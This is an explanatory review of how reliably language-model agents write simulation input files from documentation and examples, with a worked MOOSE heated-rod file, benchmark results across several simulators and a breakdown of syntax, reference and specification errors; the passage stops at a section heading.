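# How reliably language-model agents write simulation code from documentation and a few examples

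## The task: from a description to a working simulation model

A simulator is a program that computes how a described system behaves, for example by solving equations for heat, flow or electric power. Engineers use one when building and measuring the real thing would be slow or expensive. The simulator includes the numerical methods, but the user has to describe the system, and most large simulators require a specialised modelling language for this, which prevents many people from using them. In recent years researchers have therefore tried using large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in text, to write the code from a description in ordinary English. The code now often runs, but it is harder to determine whether it simulates the problem the user had in mind.

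Many modern simulators keep the description of the system separate from the program that does the computing. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues, 2023), a research roadmap for the field, points out that this separation lets people inspect and reuse the description, and lets more than one simulator execute it. Engineers call the description a simulation model, which is distinct from the language model that may have written it. The simulation model is stored in one or more input files. OpenFOAM, a widely used simulator of fluid flow, expects a directory of files, called a case, for each simulation.

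Whatever the language, the input has to contain much the same information. It specifies the geometry, divided into a mesh of small elements, and the equations to solve, with their coefficients, such as how well a metal conducts heat. Boundary conditions set what happens at the edges of the geometry, for instance that one face stays at 300 K, and initial conditions give the starting state if the system changes with time. Solver settings control the numerical method, including how small an error counts as zero.

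Few requests contain all of this. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) argues that descriptions in ordinary language inherently leave choices open, and that different ways of filling the gaps give simulations that are all physically valid but scientifically distinct. A person or program writing the input file is therefore making modelling decisions as well as translating the description.

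### A heated rod in MOOSE syntax

MOOSE, the Multiphysics Object-Oriented Simulation Environment, comes from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States and has many users in nuclear engineering. Its input files are fairly readable, and several groups have tested language models on them.

Take a metal rod of length 1 that generates heat evenly along its length while both ends stay at temperature zero. Heat flows along the rod at a rate −k u′, where u is the temperature, k is the conductivity and the prime stands for the derivative along the rod. Once the temperatures have settled, the flow has to grow along the rod by exactly the heat q generated there, which gives

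−(k u′)′ = q for 0 < x < 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

With k = 2 and q = 8 this becomes u″ = −4. Integrating twice and using the two end conditions gives u = 2x(1 − x), a parabola that peaks at 0.5 in the middle of the rod. For other constants the peak is q/(8k), so a mistake in either number alone changes the answer. A MOOSE input file for the problem looks like this, with comments after each # sign:

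```
[Mesh]
  [rod]
    type = GeneratedMeshGenerator
    dim = 1                        # a line
    nx = 20                        # 20 equal elements
    xmax = 1                       # from x = 0 to x = 1
  []
[]

[Variables]
  [u]                              # the unknown: temperature
  []
[]

[Kernels]                          # one kernel per term of the equation
  [conduction]
    type = HeatConduction          # the term -(k u')'
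    variable = u
  []
  [source]
    type = HeatSource              # the term q
    variable = u
    value = 8
  []
[]

[Materials]
  [metal]
    type = HeatConductionMaterial
    thermal_conductivity = 2       # k
  []
[]

[BCs]                              # boundary conditions
  [left_end]
    type = DirichletBC             # fixes the value of u
    variable = u
    boundary = left
    value = 0
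  []
  [right_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = u
    boundary = right
    value = 0
  []
[]

[Executioner]
  type = Steady                    # no change with time
[]

[Outputs]
  exodus = true                    # write the solution to a file
[]
```

All the object names come from MOOSE's documentation. MOOSE's *Step 1*, the first page of the heat-transfer tutorial, uses the same mesh generator, conduction kernel and material, but its simulation advances through time, so it uses `Transient` where the rod model uses `Steady`. The source term follows MOOSE's *HeatSource*, which also lists an equivalent object, `BodyForce`. With 20 elements, a mesh point falls exactly at the middle of the rod, where the computed value for this simple problem should be 0.5 to within the solver's tolerance.

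Some of the connections in the file are hard to see. The conduction block gets its conductivity, 2, through a default name. According to BlackBear's *HeatConduction*, a documentation page from an application built on MOOSE, the kernel looks by default for a material property named `thermal_conductivity`, which `HeatConductionMaterial` supplies. The mesh generator creates and numbers the boundaries `left` and `right` automatically. In BlackBear's *GeneratedMeshGenerator*, the number for `left` is 0 on a line, 3 on a rectangle and 4 on a box. The parameters carry no units, so the user has to keep the length, the 2 and the 8 consistent.

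### Why these languages are hard for a language model

Language models write Python well partly because their training text contains so much of it. That text contains much less code in a simulator's own language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MooseAgent*, extracted over 8,000 input files from the MOOSE repository and found that most had no explanatory comments. Many were test cases, which are written to exercise some feature of the software and seldom show why an engineer would choose one setting over another.

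The languages are also strict. A MOOSE input file can use only the object types that the application already contains, each with its own set of parameters. A machine-readable list of these is called a schema. A single name that isn't in the schema stops the run, even if it sounds right. In *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT 5.2 wrote input files for 200 requests without supporting software, and 10 of the files ran. Some simulators use a general programming language instead of a separate syntax. JutulDarcy, the simulator of flow in porous rock that Lie and colleagues use, takes its input as Julia code. A language model can draw on its general knowledge of Julia, but the functions and unit conventions are still specific to JutulDarcy.

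The lists of accepted names also change. In the rod's conduction kernel, for example, the parameter for choosing which conductivity to read used to be `diffusion_coefficient`. The source code in MOOSE's *LCOV* (2026), a test-coverage report from 1 July, marks that name as deprecated in favour of `thermal_conductivity`, with the date 1 July 2027 attached. A worked example on MOOSE's `HeatSource` page still uses the old name. Other changes take effect at once. MOOSE's May 2026 newsletter announced the removal of several old parameters for functions that a user defines by a formula, and the July issue announced the removal of an entire input block in one of MOOSE's numerical backends. The July issue also introduced a flag for controlling when certain calculations run, which the August issue replaced with another. A language model whose training text predates such a change will tend to write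 the old name, and an old example in its prompt makes that more likely.

### Context, retrieval, agents and harnesses

A language model's context is everything it reads before it answers: the request, any documentation and examples, and the earlier messages in the conversation. The context is the natural place to supply information missing from the training text. If it contains two or three working input files, the model can follow their pattern in a new one, including names that never occurred in its training text. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model itself does not change and the effect disappears when the examples are removed.

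The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the language model further on a chosen collection of texts. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning requires a suitable collection of texts, and the fine-tuned model can become out of date if the modelling language changes. The agents considered here are not fine-tuned.

A simulator's documentation and examples may be far too long to give the language model in full. Retrieval automatically selects which passages to include. Usually, a program turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then adds to the context the passages whose lists are closest to the request's. Zhang and colleagues did this with their MOOSE files, after having a language model write the missing annotations.

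An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It writes an input file, runs the simulator, reads the output and tries again. The loop runs on software called a harness, which supplies the context, runs the tools, keeps the files and determines when the work is finished. The harness may also set a repair budget, the maximum number of attempts. A harness can be general, like the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands for any kind of programming. Li and colleagues built theirs for MOOSE, arguing that a general one typically cannot check whether, say, a boundary name exists in the mesh.

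### Levels of correctness

An input file can be correct in six senses, and they call for different judges.

| Level | What has to hold | Who or what can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | Every block closes, and the text follows the grammar | The language's parser |
| Satisfies the schema | Object types and parameters exist, required ones are present, values are of a permitted kind | A validator with the schema for that version |
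| Starts | References between blocks, and to the mesh, lead somewhere; the simulator can set up the problem | The simulator, in the version the user will run |
| Completes | The solver converges and the run reaches its end | The simulator, in a full run |
| Matches the request | Geometry, equations, numbers and conditions are those the user asked for | The user or another expert; a program only where it has something independent to compare with |
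| Describes the real system well enough for its purpose | The simplifications do not spoil the decision that rests on the result | An engineer who knows the system, preferably with measurements |

Software can settle the first four, and the earliest checks take little computation. In MOOSE's *Input File Syntax*, for instance, giving the same parameter twice is an error unless the user marks the second as an override, and MOOSE's *Parser* describes a component that does as much checking as it can before it builds any object. For the second level, MOOSE can print its schema with the `--dump` command, and since August 2026 the printout also lists the allowed options for any parameter that has a fixed set. The third level requires information that a schema doesn't contain. For example, whether a boundary named `left` exists depends on the mesh, and one way to find out is to have the simulator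 build the mesh.

An execution check accepts a file if the simulator runs it without an error. It covers only the first four levels. How much a completed run proves depends on the simulator. JutulDarcy only reaches the end if its solver has converged and the errors in its mass balance are below set tolerances, so Lie and colleagues reasonably treat completion as evidence of physical validity. But that evidence concerns only the equations in the file, which may be wrong for the task. The first input in MOOSE's heat tutorial has no boundary conditions and starts from zero everywhere. According to the tutorial, every time step should converge instantly because zero already solves the problem. The file is fine as a first exercise, but an execution check would also pass it as an answer to someone's question about a heated part, where it would be worthless.

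The fifth level, fidelity to the request, requires the model to match what the user asked for. The rod file still runs without its line `value = 8`, but it uses a default source of 1 and gives a peak of 0.0625. A person can spot the error only if they know that the request specified 8. A program can check the result if it has an exact solution, such as 2x(1 − x), or a reference model that an expert wrote for the same problem. Benchmarks can provide these, but someone with a new engineering problem usually has neither.

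A file that follows the request faithfully can still predict reality poorly, because the request may leave out something that matters. For example, it may not mention that metals conduct heat differently as they warm up, or that a real rod loses heat through its sides. Uhrmacher and colleagues describe a simulation study as a process of revising assumptions and comparing with data until the approximation is useful. What counts as useful depends on the purpose, and some simplifications that are acceptable in a rough estimate of the peak temperature would not be acceptable in a safety case. Li and colleagues state that their automatic checks are not a full engineering validation.

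A file can meet the fifth level without meeting the four below it. For example, it can express the request perfectly but fail to parse because a closing bracket is missing. In a small test by Li and colleagues, all ten generated files matched the intended problem, and eight both ran and gave accurate numbers.

### From single prompts to coding agents

The simplest method is to send a language model a single prompt and use its output unchanged. The specialised systems of 2024 and 2025, such as MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent for OpenFOAM and Zhang and colleagues' MooseAgent, divided the work among several language-model roles, such as planner, writer and reviewer, and added retrieval and rounds of correction designed for one simulator. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering), Shi and Zhang (2026) consider this design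 sensible for the language models of the time, which planned poorly and could read only short contexts. By 2026 general coding agents could plan, run programs and repair their own errors without these additions. Shi and Zhang gave simulation tasks to four such agents, and on each of the six benchmarks in their main comparison the best of the four equalled or beat the specialised system. They took the specialised systems' scores from the original papers, so newer language models may account for part of the difference. Li and colleagues also rely on a single language model but keep the simulator-specific checks around it, so researchers have not settled how much simulator-specific support is worth building. Shi and Zhang found that one addition, the simulator's own tutorials, still helped their general agents.

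## Documentation and examples in the context

A language model that has never seen a simulator's language can still interpret the request and apply what it has learned about heat conduction, boundary conditions and program structure. For the heated rod, it also needs the conventions that MOOSE's developers chose, such as calling the source term `HeatSource` and putting the conductivity in a separate material block. Physics doesn't determine these conventions, so they have to come from the training text or the context.

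### A language almost absent from the training text

FORM is a language for the very long algebraic calculations of particle physics. It does symbolic algebra, not simulation, but it shows the same difficulty in an extreme form, because there is very little FORM code for a language model to learn from. A short program looks like this:

```
Symbols x, y;
Local F = x^2;
id x = y + 1;
Print;
.end
```

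The `id` line replaces x with y + 1, so the program prints the expanded square, y² + 2y + 1. The algebra is trivial, but a newcomer to FORM would have no reason to guess `id` or `.end`.

Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested a range of open-weight models (those anyone can download) on FORM tasks, allowing one attempt per task. On 100 open-ended tasks without documentation, none of the programs ran and every model scored zero, including one with 756 billion parameters. Chargeishvili then added the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, about two printed pages, before each request. The table compares the results with those of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning on FORM.

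| Model | Guide in context | Programs that ran (100 open-ended tasks) | Correct output (89 of those tasks) | Correct output (664 fully specified tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 756 billion parameters | Yes | 65% | 5.6% | 67.8% |
| GLM-5.2, 756 billion | Yes | 55% | 5.6% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 304 billion | Yes | 48% | 3.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 117 billion | Yes | 39% | 3.4% | 45.6% |
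| Gemma 4, 33 billion | Yes | 11% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion | Yes | 8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, 8 billion | No | 83% | 18.0% | 97.7% |

The last column is encouraging for in-context learning. When the instructions were fully specified, two pages of syntax were enough for GLM-5.2 to get three quarters of the tasks right on the first attempt. The scores in the column before it are very low partly because many of the open-ended instructions were vague. One asked for the coefficient of "a specific term" without naming the term. A program could therefore interpret an instruction sensibly and still print something different from the reference.

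Fine-tuning used 4,633 examples and took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The clearest measure of its value comes from comparing Qwen3-8B with and without it. With neither the guide nor fine-tuning, none of the model's programs for the open-ended tasks ran. The guide alone raised this to 34%, fine-tuning alone to 83%, and both together to 88%. For this model, the guide's two pages of documentation gave less than half the improvement that fine-tuning did.

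That probably overstates how much fine-tuning helps in general. The training examples came from the same automatic process as the reference solutions for the open-ended tasks, and Chargeishvili acknowledges that the fine-tuned model may have learned some of those solutions' arbitrary conventions. The advantage disappeared on a separate set of tasks from a FORM tutorial, where the fine-tuned model got 6 of 41 outputs right, against 9 for GLM-5.2 and 8 for GLM-5.3 with the guide, though 41 tasks are too few to distinguish the models. The guide was also very short, and a fuller one might have helped the large models more. Chargeishvili wrote the benchmarks and left out proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, partly because of the cost.

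The zero result also depends on the tasks. On a set of self-contained problems closer to ordinary symbolic programming, the three largest models solved 7 to 9 of 22 without documentation. The answers were confirmed by running FORM, so the models must have learned some of the language from another source.

General programming knowledge can also carry over from related languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that the models' training data contained almost no code in them. The average success rate in these languages was 9%, compared with 79% in Python and Java and 62% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket. Most of the successes in Gleam and MoonBit were on trivial tasks. A function that computes the volume of a cube has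 nearly the same body in MoonBit as in Java, so a model can write it without training on MoonBit. On a harder set of problems, no model scored above about 1%.

The types of failure also differed. In Gleam and MoonBit, most of the failed programs had syntax errors, about two thirds of them for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini. In the better-known languages, syntax errors typically accounted for less than a tenth of failures. A program with invalid syntax gives little evidence of whether the model understood the problem.

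Most simulators' languages fall somewhere between FORM and Lua. MOOSE has thousands of public input files, but Li and colleagues found that when GPT 5.2 wrote input files unaided, only 5% ran.

### Choosing the material

A harness could supply the simulator's whole manual. The manual contains most of what the model needs, but it was written for people, who can look at a figure or turn back a chapter. The simulator's source code is exact and matches the installed version, but most of it concerns how the simulator computes and little of it concerns how to describe a problem. Function signatures are shorter and keep only the names, the parameters and sometimes the types. MOOSE's schema serves a similar purpose.

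The other options require selecting material. Retrieval picks passages automatically for each request. An expert can pick code snippets by hand, which takes time for every new kind of task. The harness can also include a complete worked case, such as an entire MOOSE input file or OpenFOAM directory, which has the advantage of being known to run.

Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, compared several of these at the German Aerospace Centre. They started from a neutral description of a pipe system, a structured list of pumps, pipes, valves and tanks with their connections, numbers and units. The language model had to write a small function for each type of component, so that together the functions would turn any such list into simulation code. For a pump, this meant finding the right class in the target library,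 passing on the pump's parameters and converting the units.

The two targets were WNTR, a Python library for simulating water-supply networks, and Modelica, a modelling language in which the user declares and connects components that contain equations. Every prompt included the instructions, the format of the list and an example network. Stürmer and colleagues varied the rest of the context in five ways.

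| Context | Contents | WNTR, words | Modelica, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the common part of the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Documentation | WNTR's documentation files; annotated class descriptions for Modelica | 32,195 | 86,542 |
| Signatures | Code with the working parts removed | 36,668 | 50,142 |
| Hand-picked code | The smallest set of library code that shows the necessary calls | 6,242 | 5,477 |
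| Full source code | All relevant library files | 84,829 | 55,973 |

Stürmer and colleagues tested ten models. Three were the commercial models ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team ran the other seven on its own hardware, mostly in compressed form: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, Qwen3-Coder-Next, DeepSeek V3.2, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and Devstral 2. The team skipped any context that was too long for a model.

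The main score, the pass rate, is the share of generated functions that run on a dummy input, averaged over three attempts. It doesn't show whether the assembled system behaves correctly. To test that, Stürmer and colleagues ran the whole generated model alongside an expert-written reference model. Simulation fidelity is the share of components that were correct, meaning their average error was at most 5% of the reference value's range.

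WNTR was much easier than Modelica. Kimi K2.5, the strongest model overall, often reached a pass rate of 1.0 in WNTR but never exceeded 0.87 in Modelica. WNTR is a Python library, so every model already knew the grammar and lacked only the library's names and conventions. For Modelica, they had to learn the grammar as well. Working from a single prompt, no model produced Modelica code that could be simulated directly. When Stürmer and colleagues also asked for one complete Modelica file, without the intermediate functions, no model produced a valid one.

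Hand-picked code was the best context overall, although it was less than a tenth as long as the full source. The full source did no better than signatures, and documentation was sometimes no better than no context. Stürmer and colleagues conclude that relevance matters much more than volume, which seems right, but some of their reported results are inconsistent. They report that hand-picked code was best for every model, yet Kimi K2.5's highest Modelica score, 0.87, is also its score with the full source. They give GLM-5.1's Modelica pass rate with hand-picked code as about 0.49 in one passage, but its peak as 0.72 in another. An expert who picks the smallest sufficient code has also already done part of the task, because the choice reveals which calls the answer needs.

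### An agent that made the code run

Stürmer and colleagues then ran two of the models in OpenCode, a general coding agent, with access to the library's source. They tried the agent without a test and with a requirement to continue until its code passed a validation function, which checked only that the code ran. The table compares both versions with a single prompt containing the full source.

| Model and method | Modelica pass rate | Modelica fidelity | WNTR pass rate | WNTR fidelity |
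|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, single prompt | 0.872 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.125 |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 0.692 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.131 |
| Kimi K2.5, agent with validation | 0.923 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, single prompt | 0.462 | 0 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent | 0.256 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent with validation | 0.846 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.063 |

The rates are consistent with a set of 13 Modelica functions, so 0.923 apparently means that 36 of 39 attempts ran. The agent with validation could produce Modelica models that compiled and simulated, which single prompts had not done, but no component in those models behaved like its counterpart in the reference model. The validation function flagged missing brackets, wrong imports and misnamed arguments for the agent to fix, but it did not detect wrong units or the wrong kind of valve.

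Fidelity improved in WNTR, where Kimi K2.5's score rose from 0.125 to 0.375. But the spread between runs was as large as the average, so three runs are too few to tell how much of the gain was luck.

Stürmer and colleagues attribute the fidelity of zero to the models' inability to reason about physical laws, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The input list labels a component only as a pump or a valve, while the Modelica library has several classes of each, so a reasonable choice may differ from the reference. One wrong component can also disturb pressures and flows elsewhere in the connected pipe network. The score divides each error by the range of the reference signal, so a small offset in a nearly constant pressure can count as a failure.

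Other choices make the scores harder to interpret. Stürmer and colleagues corrected small errors such as missing brackets by hand and added the program's entry-point function themselves, which favours the models. But their automatic comparison of function calls missed valid calls that the model had placed inside a class. The benchmark was also small, with three water networks and four Modelica systems. Still, the gap between 0.923 and zero is far too large for these details to explain, and anyone reading only the pass rate would have badly misjudged the code.

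### How retrieval works and where it fails

Picking code by hand for every request defeats much of the purpose of an automatic agent, so systems usually use retrieval instead. Jia, Cui and Hug (2024), in *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations*, describe a typical setup in detail. They worked with two tools for simulating electric power systems, Daline and MATPOWER. Daline was too new to be in the training data of GPT-4o, their main model, while MATPOWER is old and widely used.

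The program first cuts the documentation into short passages, in this case of 30 words for text files and 50 for PDF manuals. An embedding model, a neural network made for the purpose, turns each passage, and later the request, into a list of numbers. A common measure of closeness between a request q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their lists,

s(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program takes the passages with the highest scores, 20 in Jia and colleagues' case, and puts them in a reserved place in the prompt. The model therefore sees at most about 1,000 words from the manual for each search. Other systems rank by shared words instead, with more weight for rare ones.

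Retrieval can go wrong at each step. A 30-word passage may describe an option without mentioning the function it belongs to, and many options only work with certain functions. Ranking finds text that resembles the request, which may not be the text needed to write the code. One of Jia and colleagues' tasks is to compute an optimal power flow, the cheapest way to run a set of generators, with the option of switching off expensive ones. The right MATPOWER function is `runuopf`, but nothing in the request resembles that name. Long requests are harder to match because a single list of numbers has to represent the network, the calculation, the solver and its tolerances, so it can end up close to general passages and far from the specific ones. The retrieval program also inserts what it found whether or not it is useful, and the German Aerospace Centre's results suggest that irrelevant text can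 do harm.

Jia and colleagues changed the first two steps. Before the search, a language model splits the request into the functions and options it probably needs, and each becomes a separate query. They also added a document to search that lists options, each with its default value, the functions it works with, and a description. GPT-4o drafted the entries from the manual, and experts corrected them.

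The tests covered 34 Daline and 35 MATPOWER tasks, with up to three attempts for Daline and five for MATPOWER. On Daline, GPT-4o scored 0% without documentation, 31% with standard retrieval and 93% with the full system. On MATPOWER, the full system scored 97%, but without the split into separate queries this fell to 63% overall and 38% on the complex tasks. So most of the benefit of the manual depended on how the program searched it.

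The MATPOWER results also show that exposure to a tool in training does not guarantee that a model can use it well. MATPOWER has been public for years, but GPT-4o on its own scored 28% on the standard tasks and 0% on the complex ones.

These are early results from 2024 models. Experts gave each attempt 100 points if it met every requirement, 50 if it did so but contained unnecessary settings, and 0 otherwise. The percentages are average scores over all permitted attempts, not shares of tasks solved, so a task solved on the second try counts for less than one solved on the first. The full system also included worked examples, step-by-step instructions and error feedback, and better retrieval accounted for only part of the rise from 31% to 93%.

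Jia and colleagues also compared their system with fine-tuning, and their result was nearly the opposite of Chargeishvili's. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 Daline examples that included all 34 test tasks, and it still scored only 52%, against 95% for their full system with the same version of GPT-4o. They argue that fine-tuning compresses its examples and loses exact details such as option names. That may be true of 50 examples, but Chargeishvili used nearly a hundred times as many, and Giagnorio and colleagues, with thousands of functions, also found that training beat anything they put in the context. Supplying material in the context is therefore the better choice for a simulator with a good manual and few examples, while a large stock of verified examples makes fine-tuning more attractive.

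### Supplying only what the model lacks

If irrelevant text is harmful, it would make sense to find out what a model already knows and leave that out. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, tried this with pandapower, a Python library for simulating electric grids. They generated 2,080 test questions from its documentation, covering all 275 public functions and classes. The questions tested four kinds of knowledge:

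- Recognition: can the model tell a real function name from invented ones?
- Recall: can it write the function's full name and its required parameters?
- Comprehension: can it choose the right description of what the function does and returns?
- Application: can it write a minimal program that calls the function and runs?

Of the nine open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters, eight scored above 0.90 on comprehension, but none of the nine reached 0.50 on application, and the best recognition score was 0.536. The models could roughly identify what pandapower's functions were for but often couldn't call them correctly. Across ten models, recall was the score most closely associated with success at writing whole programs, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

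Wu and colleagues used these scores to decide what to put in the context. A small ranking program, trained on a separate set of requests, estimates which functions a new request needs. For each function, the harness has a one-line hint, a signature, a description of the inputs and outputs, and a short example. It gives each piece a score,

score = d × max(r, t) × a × w.

Here d is the estimated need for the function, and r is the model's weakness in that kind of knowledge. The minimum t keeps a piece as a candidate when the wording of the request clearly points to it. The factor a rises for requests with several steps, and w is a fixed weight for the kind of piece. If a model's test score is s, then r = (0.5 − s)/0.5, or zero if s is above 0.5. A model that scored 0.2 at applying a function has r = 0.6, so an example of that function becomes a strong candidate. The harness adds the pieces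 with the most value for their length until it uses up its budget.

Ten open-weight models then wrote programs for 2,000 grid-analysis requests. A program counted as correct if it ran and returned the reference number. The table gives the average accuracy at the first attempt, before any repair.

| Context | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 5.8% |
| Function names and one-line hints only | 9.0% |
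| Standard retrieval by keywords | 11.0% |
| Standard retrieval by meaning | 12.1% |
| Selected pieces | 36.7% |
| All available pieces for the functions the ranking program chose | 38.1% |

Selection tripled accuracy compared with standard retrieval and came close to the result in the last row with 41% of the text. Four cheaper commercial models also improved, from between 4% and 24% unaided to between 37% and 50% with the selected pieces.

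The knowledge tests contributed little to this gain. On three of the models, Wu and colleagues replaced the measured weaknesses with a constant, as if each model knew nothing about any function. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The gain came from finding the right functions and having concise, exact material about each. That material included some rules specific to pandapower, such as which columns appear in its result tables and which phrases in a request indicate which type of analysis. They had also adapted the ranking program to the benchmark's requests, though without using the answers. In a separate comparison without that adaptation, the gain was still 28 points.

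So knowing which functions a request needs is much more useful than knowing which of them a particular model can't recall. Anyone building a harness can therefore reuse the same documentation for a new model without running another round of tests.

The remaining failures suggest a limit of documentation. All the models did better when the request named a component, such as line 54, than when it described one, such as the most heavily loaded line. In the second case, the program has to run a calculation to find the line before changing it. The documentation for the relevant function explains how to call it, but the model has to infer that the calculation is needed.

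### Names and working combinations

Documentation and examples overlap, since manuals contain examples and examples contain names. But documentation can list every permitted name, including those that no available example uses, while an example shows a few names in an arrangement that works.

Giving models only function names had mixed effects in Wu and colleagues' experiment. One 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.6% to 15.6%, but the score of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest models without documentation, fell from 13.5% to 4.2%. A list of plausible functions may lead a model to use one even though the list doesn't show what arguments it takes or where it puts its results.

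A FORM program can have every name right and still be wrong. One of Chargeishvili's tasks was to sum successive powers of a symbol with a loop. The fine-tuned model wrote a loop of valid statements that redefined the sum at each pass. The program ran, but it printed x⁵ instead of x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵, because each new definition discards the last unless a `.sort` statement separates the passes. A syntax guide could state this rule, and a working loop would show where `.sort` goes, but a list of permitted statements would not reveal it.

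Giagnorio and colleagues compared examples with documentation. In one condition, they gave the model the five existing functions most similar to the task. In the other, a smaller model planned the task, searched the official documentation for each step and summarised what it found. Examples reduced grammar errors by 15% and documentation by 9%. Examples also had a modest lead in success rate, which was higher in 15 of 24 comparisons. The summaries may have omitted some of the documentation's exact syntax. Neither method solved many of the hard tasks. With five examples, GPT-4o solved 1.2% of those in Gleam, and the best result on those in MoonBit was about 12%.

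For simulation, a complete worked case may help more than these figures suggest, because much of an input file stays the same between problems. When Shi and Zhang gave a general coding agent OpenFOAM's tutorials, its score on the benchmark FoamBench rose from 80.9% to 96.4%.

Documentation and examples both have to match the installed version of the software. *ChronoLLM* (Wang, Negrut and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 changes to PyChrono, the Python interface to a simulator of moving mechanical systems, such as the renaming of `SetBodyFixed` to `SetFixed` and `ChVectorD` to `ChVector3d`. When GPT-4o mini was asked for a double pendulum without any documentation, it used the outdated `ChVectorD` and called a function, `GetGround`, that doesn't exist.

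Wang and colleagues found only modest gains from supplying current documentation and examples together. Another language model graded the scripts on three scales. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 41.9 to 48.6 on one scale but fell from 41.1 to 40.1 on another. Fine-tuning also had mixed results, raising GPT-4o mini's score from 41.8 to 68.0 on one scale and lowering it from 43.2 to 38.0 on another. Because the changes differ so much between scales, it's hard to tell how much the scripts improved.

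The heated rod shows why a model usually needs both documentation and examples. MOOSE's first heat-transfer tutorial is a complete working file that shows how the conduction kernel gets its conductivity, which the schema doesn't make obvious. But to turn the tutorial file into the rod simulation, the model has to add `HeatSource` and `DirichletBC` and make the simulation `Steady`. The tutorial file contains none of those names, so the model has to know them already or find them in the documentation.

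## Errors of syntax, reference and specification

When a language model has neither learned a name nor found it in the documentation, it writes a plausible one anyway. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the context and what it has written so far. For a file of n tokens,

P(file) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

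Training a language model raises the probabilities it assigns to text that people have written. The calculation of these probabilities does not check whether an object exists or whether a number matches the request. This rarely matters in Python, because the most probable continuation is usually correct. For a language with little training text, the probabilities come largely from related languages and general naming habits.

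Errors in the generated code fall into three kinds that require different checks. Syntax and schema errors break the rules of the modelling language, so a parser or validator can find them. A reference error is a name that refers to nothing or to the wrong object, and finding it requires checking the name against the mesh, the other files or the simulator itself. A specification error is a valid description of the wrong problem, so finding it requires a reference model or someone who knows what the user wanted.

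### Syntax and schema errors

Each of these lines could turn up in a generated version of the heated-rod file:

```
bc = DirichletBC(V, 0, left)       # borrowed from a Python library
type = UniformHeatSource           # invented: the object is HeatSource
diffusion_coefficient = k_metal    # obsolete: now thermal_conductivity
# (no [Executioner] block)         # missing: how to solve the equations
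```

The first line imitates FEniCS, a Python library that solves the same kind of equation and also has an object called `DirichletBC`. Once the model has written that name, it is likely to continue with a Python-style list of arguments. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models with and without access to a compiler. For models without one, code in the wrong language, usually Python, was the second most common cause of compile errors, after ordinary syntax errors.

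Language models invent object names because simulators name their objects in regular patterns. MOOSE has `HeatConduction` and `HeatConductionMaterial`, so other combinations of the same words look equally likely whether or not the object exists. The problem is common enough that simulator developers now warn users about it. *AI (LLM)-Assisted Input File Design*, a documentation page for the plasma simulator WarpX, states that language models tend to invent options and may miss the physics the user has in mind.

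Models are likely to use obsolete names because their training text includes old files, although a name such as `diffusion_coefficient` is an error only in versions that no longer accept it. They also leave out blocks because manuals usually explain one block at a time and many of the examples in the training text are fragments. A model may also write a placeholder instead of working code. *Solution-oriented Agent-based Models Generation with Verifier-assisted Iterative In-context Learning* (2024) describes a system that sorts defects in generated code into compilation errors and missing details, such as empty functions. Python accepts empty functions, so the system has to search the code for them separately.

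### Reference errors

The next fragment satisfies MOOSE's schema in every line but still fails:

```
[BCs]
  [left_end]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = u
    boundary = left_end            # the mesh calls this boundary left
    value = 0
  []
[]
```

The name `left_end` occurs three lines earlier, so a model is likely to repeat it. The correct name, `left`, may not occur anywhere in the text, because the mesh generator creates it automatically. Language models are generally good at copying names they have already seen, so reference errors are most likely when the definition is outside the context or when the model uses a name before writing the block that defines it.

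Power-grid simulations have the same difficulty. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for ANDES, a Python library that computes voltages and flows in electric grids. Every load and generator in an ANDES case has an index, and a model that hasn't seen the list has to guess. The agent therefore reads the indices from the loaded case and adds them to the prompt. Models also confuse the user's uploaded file with the benchmark grids that come with ANDES, a mistake that She and colleagues consider one of the most common causes of errors in such code. It is more worrying than a wrong index, because a benchmark grid loads and runs without errors.

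In MOOSE, boundary 0 of a generated mesh is the left end of a line but the bottom edge of a rectangle. If a model copies `boundary = 0` from a one-dimensional example into a file for a flat plate, the file will set the temperature on the bottom edge instead of the left, and MOOSE will still run it. This is a specification error rather than a reference error, because boundary 0 exists in both meshes.

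### Correct lines and broken files

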